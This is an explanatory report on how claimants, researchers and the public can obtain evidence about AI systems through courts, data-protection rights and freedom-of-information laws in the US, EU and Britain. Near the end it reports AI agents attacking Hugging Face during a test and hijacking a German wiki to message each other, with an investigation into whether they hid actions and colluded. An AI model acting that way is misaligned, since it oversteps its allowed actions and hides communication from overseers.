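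Some courts require a warning instead of granting access. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin judge had consulted a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program, before sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis wanted to know how the program weighed each factor. The state's supreme court held that the process was fair because he could see his score, check his own answers and read the company's guide. It told officials to warn judges that the method was secret and that nobody had yet validated the program for Wisconsin, but Loomis still could not find out whether his score was wrong.

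Claimants also cannot obtain test results when no tests were run. In Idaho, disabled people sued over a tool that had cut their care budgets, and the court ordered the state to hand over its data and formula. The plaintiffs also asked for tests of accuracy and bias, but the state had never run any. In *Mobley*, Workday said it had no evaluation data because its product was "an algorithm, not a model", although its own fact sheet mentioned statistical tests for bias. The judge accepted the company's answer. If courts accept such answers too readily, companies may decide it is safer not to test.

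Even full access to a system may not let an expert reproduce its output. Teachers in Houston sued over a secret formula that scored them by their pupils' test results. Their expert received some of the source code but could not reproduce the scores, because each teacher's score depended on data about every other teacher. An expert who examined a chatbot's weights might similarly be unable to reproduce its answers without the user's conversation history, the company's hidden instructions and enough computing power.

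### A proposed test for access

Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test to help judges decide these disputes. It would not change the rules of discovery, and judges could ignore it.

In step 1, the judge compares what each side has, including models, data, documents, logs, expertise and computing power. The request fails if the claimant could already prove the case, or could not prove it even with everything the company has. In step 2, the judge works out the least access that would let the claimant reproduce the basis of the claim. The request passes if its ratio of benefit to risk for the company is at least as high as the ratio for that minimum access.

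Suppose a publisher sues a developer whose chatbot repeats the publisher's paywalled articles. The baseline would be permission to query the developer's models systematically to see which articles they reproduce. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Request | Benefit to the publisher | Risk to the developer | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query the models (baseline) | 10 | 2 | 5 | Sets the minimum score |
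| Search the training data | 18 | 3 | 6 | Passes |
| Receive the full weights | 20 | 20 | 1 | Fails |

The publisher could search the training data but not take the weights. In step 3, the developer may offer a substitute that is just as useful and scores at least as well. For example, it might offer URL matching alone, with a benefit of 14 and a risk of 2, for a score of 7. A judge could still reject this offer because URL matching would miss copies of the publisher's articles on other websites.

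Judges would find it hard to estimate these numbers. Cen and colleagues define the benefit as what the claimant would have to spend to reproduce the access. Training a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so under this definition access to the weights has a huge benefit even if they would prove little about copying. The risk depends on the value of a secret and the chance that it leaks. The company knows most about both and gains by exaggerating them.

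A ratio can also mislead. In another invented example, a request with a benefit of 40 and a risk of 10 scores 4, so it fails against the baseline of 5 despite offering four times the benefit. The test also counts only the risk to the company, even though users are the people most at risk when a claimant asks for ChatGPT conversations.

Even without the numbers, the steps would guarantee the claimant some access if the claim has a basis, and would make the company propose a workable alternative instead of simply refusing. For a family like the Raines, the baseline might be querying the version of the chatbot their son used, with his conversation history loaded. OpenAI could offer to have a neutral expert run the queries instead.

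### New EU rules on evidence

In many EU countries, claimants can obtain much less evidence through the courts than they can in the United States. The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, narrows the gap for people injured by defective products. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law.

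Under Article 9, a claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then require the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The judge must consider trade secrets and can protect them, for instance by limiting who sees a document. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which matters when the evidence is millions of lines of logs. The company can demand evidence from the claimant in the same way.

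Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence. The company can try to disprove this, but the claimant no longer has to show what was wrong inside the model. American judges can impose a similar penalty, but usually only after a long dispute like the one between the Times and OpenAI.

The claimant must still prove the injury and show that the defect caused it. Causation may be the hardest part of a case about suicide. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

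Suppose a German family sues a chatbot company over their daughter's death. Her saved conversations with the chatbot and her medical records might be enough to make the claim plausible, though no court has yet decided how much evidence is enough. The family could then request the company's safety tests and reports of similar incidents. Article 9 covers evidence rather than the model itself, so a test of the chatbot would depend on the German court's ordinary power to appoint an expert.

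Whether the directive covers the family's case would depend on when the company released the version the daughter used. Chatbots already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, which has no disclosure rule. But the new directive's preamble treats a substantial software update as a new product for this purpose, so an older chatbot could come under the new rules when its maker replaces the underlying model.

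The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. A newspaper could not use it in a copyright case, nor could a job applicant use it in a discrimination case.

The job applicant might have benefited from the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and decided to withdraw in 2025 after governments and legislators failed to agree. It would have let people with a plausible claim request evidence before suing if the company had already refused to provide it. Courts could also have ordered companies to preserve evidence. If a company disobeyed during a lawsuit, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. These rules would have covered only high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment tools, so they might not have helped a family suing over a general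 chatbot.

The new directive does not apply in Great Britain, where it is unclear whether product liability law covers software sold on its own. English courts order each side to disclose documents, including ones that damage its case, so a family that sued there for negligence could still obtain internal records.

### What stays secret

American claimants usually cannot publish what they obtain through discovery. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), a religious group sued a newspaper for defamation, and the newspaper obtained information about the group's donors and members through discovery. The Supreme Court upheld an order that barred the newspaper from publishing it.

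The public has a better chance of seeing evidence once a party relies on it in court. When the Times asked for judgment in its case in September 2026, its brief quoted internal messages and testimony. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that the head of ChatGPT had called AI products an "existential threat" to publishers and "largely substitutive". The brief also quoted a Microsoft director who had called the use of people's work to train AI "the largest theft of labor in human history". The underlying documents remained sealed or redacted at the companies' request, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping ‘the largest theft of labor’*, so readers saw the passages the Times had picked but could not check them against the rest.

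Cases that settle early reveal much less. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbot companions, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her case, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which was also a defendant, agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. A settlement can compensate a grieving family and spare them a trial, but academics and watchdog groups lose what may be their only chance to see the company's internal records.

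People who sue later can sometimes obtain evidence produced in an earlier lawsuit. In *Foltz v. State Farm* (2003), the federal appeals court that covers California held that judges should generally favour sharing discovery material with people who are suing the same company over similar matters. A second family could therefore ask for documents that the first had obtained, provided it followed the same secrecy rules. Florida goes further and forbids its own courts to issue orders that conceal a public hazard, though lawyers could dispute whether a chatbot is one.

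## Can people see the records an AI company or its customer holds about them?

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people in the EU make a company show them the records it holds about them, without suing it or persuading a regulator to act. They can also demand an explanation if a machine made an important decision about them, but neither right lets them examine the model itself.

### What a chatbot user can ask for

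A chatbot user can ask the company for a copy of the data it holds about them. The company must also explain what it uses the data for, who receives it, how long it will keep it and where it got any data the user did not provide. The company normally has a month to reply, or three if the request is complex, and the first copy is free.

Users do not have to give a reason for requesting their data. The Court of Justice confirmed this in 2023 in the case of a German patient who wanted his dental records because he suspected malpractice. Someone considering suing a chatbot company can therefore request their data long before a court would order the company to disclose evidence.

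The copy a user receives under Article 15 of the GDPR should include their conversations, uploaded files, account details and any memories the chatbot has stored about them, as well as information the company has created about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice said that a woman could use the right of access to obtain a credit profile a company had generated about her. By the same logic, if a safety filter flagged a user's messages as a sign of self-harm and the company stored the flag with the account, the user has a strong claim to see it. The company could try to withhold details that would help people evade the filter, but it could not refuse the whole request. A download button that returns only conversations does not satisfy Article 15, so users who want the flags can request them specifically.

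Data collected to train a company's models is harder to obtain. A person's name may appear on thousands of web pages in a training set, and the company may say that it cannot find them. In 2024 the privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT kept giving a public figure the wrong date of birth, and that OpenAI had not properly answered the person's request for their data and its source. Later that year, European data protection authorities said that whether a model's weights contain personal data depends on the model. Even if they do, the person could ask only for their own data, not for the weights.

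The GDPR does not protect dead people's data, which is a serious limitation for a family that blames a chatbot for a relative's death. Each country can make its own rules on this, and Italy lets relatives exercise a dead person's data rights in some circumstances. Elsewhere, a family that cannot open the account may have to sue to get the conversations.

### The woman who was refused a €10 phone contract

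Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing credit. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions.

Lenders often buy scores from another company, which used to make it unclear who had made the decision. The credit agency could say it had only supplied a number, and the lender could say it had not calculated the score. In 2023, in another case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains.

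The Dun & Bradstreet case concerned an Austrian woman, whom the court called CK. A mobile phone company refused her a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit too poor. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

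An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. When CK tried to have the ruling enforced, a court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what she should receive. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value given to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this, the expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to hand over scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

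The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain which of her data it had used and how, even if the system was complex. Sending her a formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if she had lived at the same address for two more years.

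Dun & Bradstreet argued that further details were trade secrets. Austrian law generally refused access in such cases, but the CJEU held that a country cannot decide in advance whether the person gets access. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to know. The same applies if the information includes other people's data.

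This gives CK a readable explanation, but she may not be able to check it. The company writes it, and had already sent her a score that did not match the one that counted against her. The authority or court can compare the explanation with the formula and other people's scores even if CK never sees them, but she may have to wait a long time. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after the Austrian court had found in her favour.

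### The AI Act's right to an explanation

A company can avoid the GDPR's right to an explanation by having an employee genuinely review each decision. Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of these cases. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can demand an explanation of a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

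The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, must give the explanation. If an employer rejects someone with the help of a recruitment tool built on a frontier model, the applicant must ask the employer, not the tool's maker or the model's developer. The employer must explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision.

In a legal opinion for Austria's social ministry, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) argue that Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers any use of a system that could substantially influence the result. They accept that the SCHUFA ruling has made Article 86 less necessary. The article does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

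Views differ on how much an explanation must reveal. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it should help people spot breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human supervision, so that they can complain. This would be useful, but it goes beyond the wording of Article 86. Under that wording, an employer could describe the tool's role and the main reasons for a rejection without saying whether anyone had tested the tool for bias. BEUC wants official guidelines to settle the matter.

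Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has no practical effect yet. The Digital Omnibus, which became the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left Article 86 unchanged but delayed until December 2027 the rules that define these systems as high-risk. Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, so the employer's argument that it does not cover these systems yet is stronger than an applicant's argument that the Act already lists them in an annex.

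The Omnibus also postponed the deployer's duty to tell people that it has used a high-risk system on them. Without that notice, an applicant may not know to ask about the system. Wendehorst and Dorffner suggest that if there are objective signs of AI use, for instance because it is common in the industry, the company should have to give some information about how it reached its decision.

Even after December 2027, the Act will cover systems that were on the market before then only if their design changes significantly. An employer that keeps using an older tool might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

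### A rejected loan applicant

Suppose a woman in Vienna applies for an €8,000 consumer loan. The lender's software sends her application and bank statements to a general-purpose model, along with instructions for judging risk. The model returns a risk grade and a short summary, and an employee rejects the application.

She can use the GDPR's right to an explanation if the employee simply followed the grade. Even if the employee properly reviewed her case, she may have a right under the EU's newer Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. It lets borrowers request an explanation and a human review whenever a credit check involves automated processing of their data. Article 86 will therefore probably matter less to her than to a rejected job applicant.

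| What she asks for | Can she get it? |
|---|---|
| Her application data, the risk grade and the model's summary | Yes, from the lender under Article 15 of the GDPR |
| The reasons for the rejection and what would have changed the result | Yes, from the lender, under the GDPR or consumer credit law |
| The lender's instructions to the model | Perhaps; the lender can claim a trade secret, and the authority or a court would then decide |
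| Other applicants' grades | Not normally, though the authority or a court may examine them |
| The developer's evaluations of the model | No, because they contain no data about her |
| The model's weights | No |

The data alone may help her challenge the decision. Wendehorst and Dorffner note that the new consumer credit rules bar lenders from using health data or information from social networks in a credit check. If the model's summary mentions payments to a clinic, she has grounds for a challenge.

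The lender may find the explanation harder to produce. It could ask the model why it gave her a poor grade, but language models can give plausible reasons that had little to do with their answers. A better method is to change one detail, such as her income, and run the application again. The lender would have to do this many times, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. If the lender still cannot say what drove the grade, it should not be using the model for this purpose, since the Court of Justice does not accept complexity as an excuse.

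She might also suspect that the model marks down people with foreign names. She could ask the lender to rerun her application under a different name, but the Court of Justice did not say that applicants may choose which details to vary. Even if the lender agreed, a single rerun would prove little. To show a pattern, she would need other applicants' results or a proper test of the system, and her data rights don't entitle her to either.

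The model's developer normally handles her data on the lender's behalf, so it owes her no explanation. If it keeps a copy of the lender's queries for its own purposes, such as detecting misuse, she could ask it for that copy too.

### The same applicant in the United States or Britain

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that refuses someone credit must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, even if no computer was involved in the decision. The lender must either state the specific reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that they can request them. Federal rules do not let it say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The applicant can sue if the lender does not comply.

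This avoids the European argument over whether a decision was automated. But a short list of reasons, such as insufficient income, gives her less information than she could get in Vienna. The Act gives her no general right to the model's summary or the rest of the lender's file.

California's privacy law comes closer to the GDPR, letting chatbot users ask for a copy of their personal information, including conclusions the company has drawn about them. From January 2027, people will also be able to ask how a company used automated technology to make certain significant decisions about them. But the law exempts much of the data lenders hold and mostly leaves enforcement to state officials.

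Britain kept the right of access, but under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 a company only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search. The Act also gives companies more freedom to make automated decisions. People can still ask for information about a significant decision, contest it and have a human review it.

### Why researchers seldom benefit

The academic worried about biological weapons would get only their own conversations and account data from an access request. The Midas Project would get nothing in its own name, because the GDPR protects people, not organisations.

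Researchers can obtain records about many people by asking them to request their own data and share it. Jef Ausloos and Michael Veale set out the method in *Researching with Data Rights* (2020). In 2018 two German campaign groups, AlgorithmWatch and Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, asked the public to request their SCHUFA files and pass on copies. Journalists analysed more than 2,000 of them and found that some people had poor scores although their files showed no missed payments.

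In 2025 Reuben Binns of Oxford University and colleagues published a study of 1.5 million trips, using records that 258 British Uber drivers had obtained from the company. They found that Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29% after it changed its pricing system in 2023. Uber does not publish the data outsiders would need to calculate this trip by trip, and it could not veto the study.

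Chatbot users could do something similar. Several hundred people whose accounts a company had suspended could pool their conversations and safety flags, and researchers could check whether the filter treated similar messages differently. The volunteers would not be a random sample, since people with a grievance are more likely to take part, and the researchers would have to protect anyone else mentioned in the conversations. The researchers would also learn only how the filter had treated the volunteers, not what the company's own tests had found.

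This method may become harder to use. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR so that companies could refuse access requests, or charge for them, if people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The proposal was separate from the AI Act changes that became law in July 2026. Companies could cite such a rule against requests made for research campaigns, although volunteers could reply that the right is meant to let them find out how a company scores or flags them.

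## Can the public obtain the government's files on AI models?

A government may hold copies of a developer's safety tests, which requests for personal data won't reveal. The United States, the EU and Britain all let people ask for official records without giving a reason.

These laws work well for some AI records. In 2025 *Wired* asked the US Federal Trade Commission for the complaints it had received about ChatGPT and obtained about 200, including a few from people who said the chatbot had caused or worsened delusions. A bereaved family could make the same request to look for similar cases. Communications between developers and officials are much harder to obtain.

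### The request for the White House's AI framework

The US government finished its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models around 1 August 2026 but did not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only participating companies would learn the details. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that even those companies were essentially relying on memory.

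On 7 August the American nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four federal agencies for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies (*Freedom of Information Act Request*, 2026). It also asked for the terms, participants and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and AI companies coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities.

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), agencies normally have 20 working days to answer a request. A requester can ask for faster treatment if it is "primarily engaged in disseminating information" and the public urgently needs to know, and the agency has ten days to decide whether to grant this. Courts had already accepted that Protect Democracy met the first condition, but an academic or a bereaved family often would not.

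The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy from the White House, replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. That was plausible, since it processed 110 requests in the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year and still had a backlog of 144 (Office of the National Cyber Director, 2026). The Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security missed the ten-day deadline, and the White House science office asked Protect Democracy to send its request another way.

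Protect Democracy sued all four agencies on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) said the group did not want classified information, such as the benchmarks that determine which models the framework covers. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) asked the court to order the agencies to hand over the records by 30 September, when a law protecting companies that share cybersecurity information with the government was due to expire. Congress had to decide whether to renew that law without knowing how GOLD EAGLE worked.

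On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The group now wanted the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms officials had given to AI companies, records of the legal authority for both programmes, and documents identifying the "trusted partners", the organisations allowed to use a model before its general release.

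### Thirty records, all withheld

On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director answered for all four agencies. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and refused to release any of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the office refused despite the September agreement, but agreements like this usually settle what an agency will search for and still let it claim exemptions.

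The office also sent a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it. The name comes from *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), in which a law professor had sought government reports on how agencies managed their staff. The appeals court recognised that he could not argue about documents he had never seen, so it required the government to describe and justify what it was keeping back. Bot Mutiny's account of the index gives these entries:

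| Record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The list shows that in June, five weeks before the date on the framework, officials were already telling companies which partners could use an unreleased model. The only record the government offered on the legal authority for the two programmes was the draft order, which includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The index contains no terms for GOLD EAGLE.

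### The government's case for secrecy

The White House has argued that parts of the reviews need to stay secret because national-security tests could involve classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This is a good reason to protect the tests, since a hostile government could learn from them which abilities the United States worries about. There is also a case for protecting the partners' names, because spies with a list of organisations that have early access to a powerful hacking tool would know whom to target.

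The case for secrecy is weaker for the rules on how a company submits a model and how officials choose partners. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. The groups argued that secrecy could entrench the most powerful developers and leave open-source companies uninformed.

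FOIA starts from a presumption of disclosure, so the government has to fit each record into an exemption.

**Exemption 1** covers information that the government has properly classified to protect national defence or foreign policy. Officials wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which is the usual test for Top Secret material. But in August a White House official had suggested to reporters that the framework was unclassified, while adding that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) also noted that the president's June order classified the benchmarks and thresholds but not the framework.

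The government may have classified the framework later. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, allows officials to classify a document after someone has requested it, if they consider each document separately under a senior official's direction. Protect Democracy can ask the court to check whether they did so, but judges usually accept a classification if the government's explanation is logical and plausible.

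**Exemption 3** covers information that another statute keeps secret. The government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire in September. That law protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government. A description of a software flaw would clearly qualify, but it is difficult to see how the government's own procedure for reviewing models would.

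**Exemption 5** covers internal documents that the government could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. Officials relied on three privileges, which protect presidential communications, deliberations before a decision, and advice from lawyers. The last two fit the draft executive order well but not the framework, because it is a finished document and officials showed it to companies.

The privilege for presidential communications can cover finished documents, but in 2013 a federal judge ordered the release of a presidential directive on foreign aid because the government had circulated it well beyond the president's close advisers. That directive was unclassified. Because the government needs only one valid exemption to withhold a record, the ruling would help Protect Democracy only if Exemption 1 does not apply.

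Agencies must also release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts. The government replied that it could not separate anything. That is hard to believe for all seven pages of the framework, because the June order had already disclosed that the government may have up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. A judge can settle the point by reading the pages in private.

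Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, and news outlets had reported none by early December. Similar cases have gone badly for requesters. Cato Institute's *Why Is President Trump's DOJ Protecting Biden's CBDC Plan?* (2026) describes a researcher's November 2022 request for the Justice Department's analysis of whether a digital dollar would need new legislation. The department refused in 2025, citing deliberations and legal advice. The researcher sued in April 2026, and the case was dismissed that autumn.

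### Business secrets and voluntary submissions

The government also used **Exemption 4**, for confidential business information, to withhold the messages about trusted partners. It said it had derived the partners' names from customer lists that companies gave it in confidence. This exemption matters most to the academic who wants a developer's tests for biological weapons.

Until 2019, to withhold a company's information, the government had to show in most courts that releasing it would cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amount each shop received from customers paying with food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential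 at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. It did not decide whether the government's promise is necessary.

A developer can meet this test easily. It keeps its internal evaluations private, and its testing agreements with the government normally include confidentiality terms.

Courts had already given extra protection to companies that submit information voluntarily. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), a campaign group wanted safety reports that the nuclear industry's institute had shared with the regulator. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the government can withhold voluntary submissions if the company would not customarily release them to the public. It reasoned that companies would otherwise stop sharing such information.

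Frontier developers' dealings with CAISI, the federal government's testing unit, are similar because the developers could stop submitting models if the government published what they sent. But the argument is awkward for the academic, because the government can more easily keep a safety test secret when it has less power to demand the test.

Requesters can also rely on a 2016 change in the law, which requires agencies to show that disclosure would foreseeably harm an interest protected by the exemption they cite. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a case about a drug trial, the federal appeals court in New York held that for Exemption 4 this means the company's commercial or financial interests. The drug company won that case, but an agency might struggle to explain how disclosing an old test of a retired model would harm its developer.

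An academic might do better by asking for the government's own test results. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Trump administration officials reportedly ordered the halt to CAISI's public reports. Unpublished results are still agency records, though, and Exemption 4 protects only information that the government obtained from someone else. In 2010 an appeals court refused to let the Federal Reserve use it to withhold details of emergency loans the Fed had made to banks. CAISI could still redact whatever it learned from the developer, and could invoke Exemption 1 if it used classified benchmarks.

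Officials can also avoid creating a record. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that research data in private hands did not become agency records just because the government had paid for the research and had a right to obtain the data. If CAISI's staff read a developer's test report on the company's computer and leave without a copy, nobody can obtain the report from the government through a records request.

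### AI laws that add their own exclusions

California's public records law normally requires an agency that withholds a document to show either that a specific exemption applies or that the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure. A judge can reject the agency's justification.

California's SB 53 completely exempts developers' confidential filings from public records requests. A newspaper that requested an incident report after a disaster would therefore be refused, even if the report contained no trade secrets and showed that the state had ignored a warning. The law lets the state share incident reports with federal agencies, and someone could request the federal copy under FOIA, but Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information, would probably apply. The FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, would add its own exemption from FOIA.

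The EU's AI Act is less absolute. Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect the confidential information they obtain under the Act, including trade secrets and source code. It does not expressly override the EU's general law on access to documents, so the Commission has to apply both.

### Asking the EU's AI Office for documents

Under Regulation 1049/2001, anyone who lives in the EU can ask for documents held by the Commission, including ones that companies sent it. The Commission may also accept requests from people and organizations outside the EU, such as the Midas Project, but the regulation does not require it to. The Commission has 15 working days to reply and can extend this by another 15. Anyone refused can ask it to reconsider, and then go to the EU's General Court or the European Ombudsman.

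The Commission must refuse to release a file if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. It may consult the company, but the company cannot veto disclosure.

The academic would most like to see the reports that developers file under the general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Before releasing a model, signatories must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report covering the model's risks, their mitigation and any external evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The AI Office may not hold other documents, since companies give it their general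 model documentation only when it asks, according to ETO AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*.

No public decision appears to have dealt with a request for one of these safety reports. The Commission could refuse by relying on a general presumption, which lets it withhold a whole category of documents without examining each one. The Court of Justice accepted such a presumption for state-aid investigations in *Commission v Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* (2010). It reasoned that the state-aid rules gave interested companies no right to see the file, and that a public right to see it would undermine those rules. The AI Act's rules give only the accused developer access to the file, so the Commission could make much the same argument.

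A case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, offers a more encouraging precedent. Someone asked the Commission for a risk assessment that X, the social media company, filed in 2023. The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman blasts EU executive for withholding key social media risk report* reported that the ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, rejected the Commission's use of a general presumption to withhold the document and its claim that it could not judge for itself what was commercially sensitive. The Commission still did not follow her recommendation.

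Her reasoning may not fully apply to AI models. She relied on platforms having to publish their risk reports eventually, which meant that only the sensitive parts could stay secret. Signatories of the AI code need to publish only a summary of their model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. But her second point applies equally to the AI Office, which could hardly supervise developers if it could not tell a trade secret from a safety finding.

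Requests for less sensitive files can still take months. In December 2025 a researcher asked for documents about how the code was drafted, including who took part and what they submitted. The Commission missed its original deadline and then its extended one. In February 2026 it asked him to limit his request to 15 documents, although there were hundreds of submissions alone. He objected that 15 was too few for research, and the Commission then replied in stages.

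Delay is a common complaint. Disputes over access to documents made up more than 40% of the ombudsman's cases in 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU transparency complaints spike as Ombudsman warns of document delays*. In October 2026, 15 media and press freedom organisations asked the Commission to revoke internal procedures from December 2024 that they said had restricted access, according to Arab News' *Media groups press EU for greater transparency over Gaza documents*.

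### Asking Britain about its AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers it. Anyone in the world can send the department a request, and it normally has 20 working days to answer. Parliament did exempt the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another public body that funds AI safety research, from the Act.

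In 2025 *New Scientist* used the Act to obtain from the department the questions that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT as part of his job. The institute's unpublished test results would be much harder to obtain, and no published ruling appears to have dealt with a request for them.

Several exemptions could apply. The Act protects information that a developer gave the institute in confidence. It also protects information from or about the intelligence agencies, which could cover joint work on cyberattacks. The department can also withhold information that would harm national security or a company's commercial interests, but it must first weigh that harm against the public interest. It could argue that publication would make developers less willing to submit models, which is a serious argument because Anthropic refused to submit one in September 2026.

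The academic has a better chance of obtaining the contracts that set out what the institute may test and publish. In a 2006 case about Ryanair's deal with an airport owned by Derry City Council, a tribunal held that the agreed terms of a contract are not normally information that one side "obtained" from the other, so the exemption for confidential information did not cover them. The department could still claim that publishing the terms would harm the developer commercially, but it would have to justify this clause by clause. If it refused, the academic could complain to the Information Commissioner, who can order disclosure.

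### Telling regulators more without telling the public

Confidentiality can make regulators better informed. A developer that expects journalists to read its incident reports will have its lawyers write them, and may report only what the law clearly requires. If the regulator can keep a report private, the developer risks less by describing a near miss in detail. This is the best argument for SB 53's exemption, and the court made a similar one about nuclear safety.

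As a result, outsiders cannot tell whether the company reported honestly or whether the regulator acted on the report. In 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to send each other messages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission confirmed it had received a report but would not say when. Such reports are due "without undue delay", so the date would have helped show whether OpenAI had complied.

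The public learned far more about the break-in at Hugging Face, but not from any government's files. OpenAI published a 37-page report in August 2026. On the same day two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity, as Protect Democracy noted in its complaint. OpenAI had invited them to investigate and could have kept the transcripts to itself.

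## Do researchers have a right of access, or only the developer's permission?

In the United States and the EU, independent researchers have no general right to examine an unreleased model, study a model's internals or read a developer's internal records. Anyone can test a released chatbot, at some risk to their account. Researchers need the developer's agreement for deeper access, unless the European Commission appoints them to examine a model. METR and Redwood Research, for example, needed that agreement to study the Hugging Face break-in.

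The agreement settles what the researchers may investigate, which models they can use, how long they have and who pays. It also settles what they must keep secret, what the developer can remove from their report and whether they need its approval to publish. Researchers can refuse bad terms, but nobody else can offer them the same model, so the developer has most of the bargaining power.

### Six days at OpenAI

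OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which a model must exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident, as Goyal, Cen and Ho noted in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026).

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let two METR employees and a Redwood researcher working for METR investigate the attack. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), lists the seven questions they could answer:

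- Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
- What instructions had the agents received?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to hide their actions?
- Did they work together?
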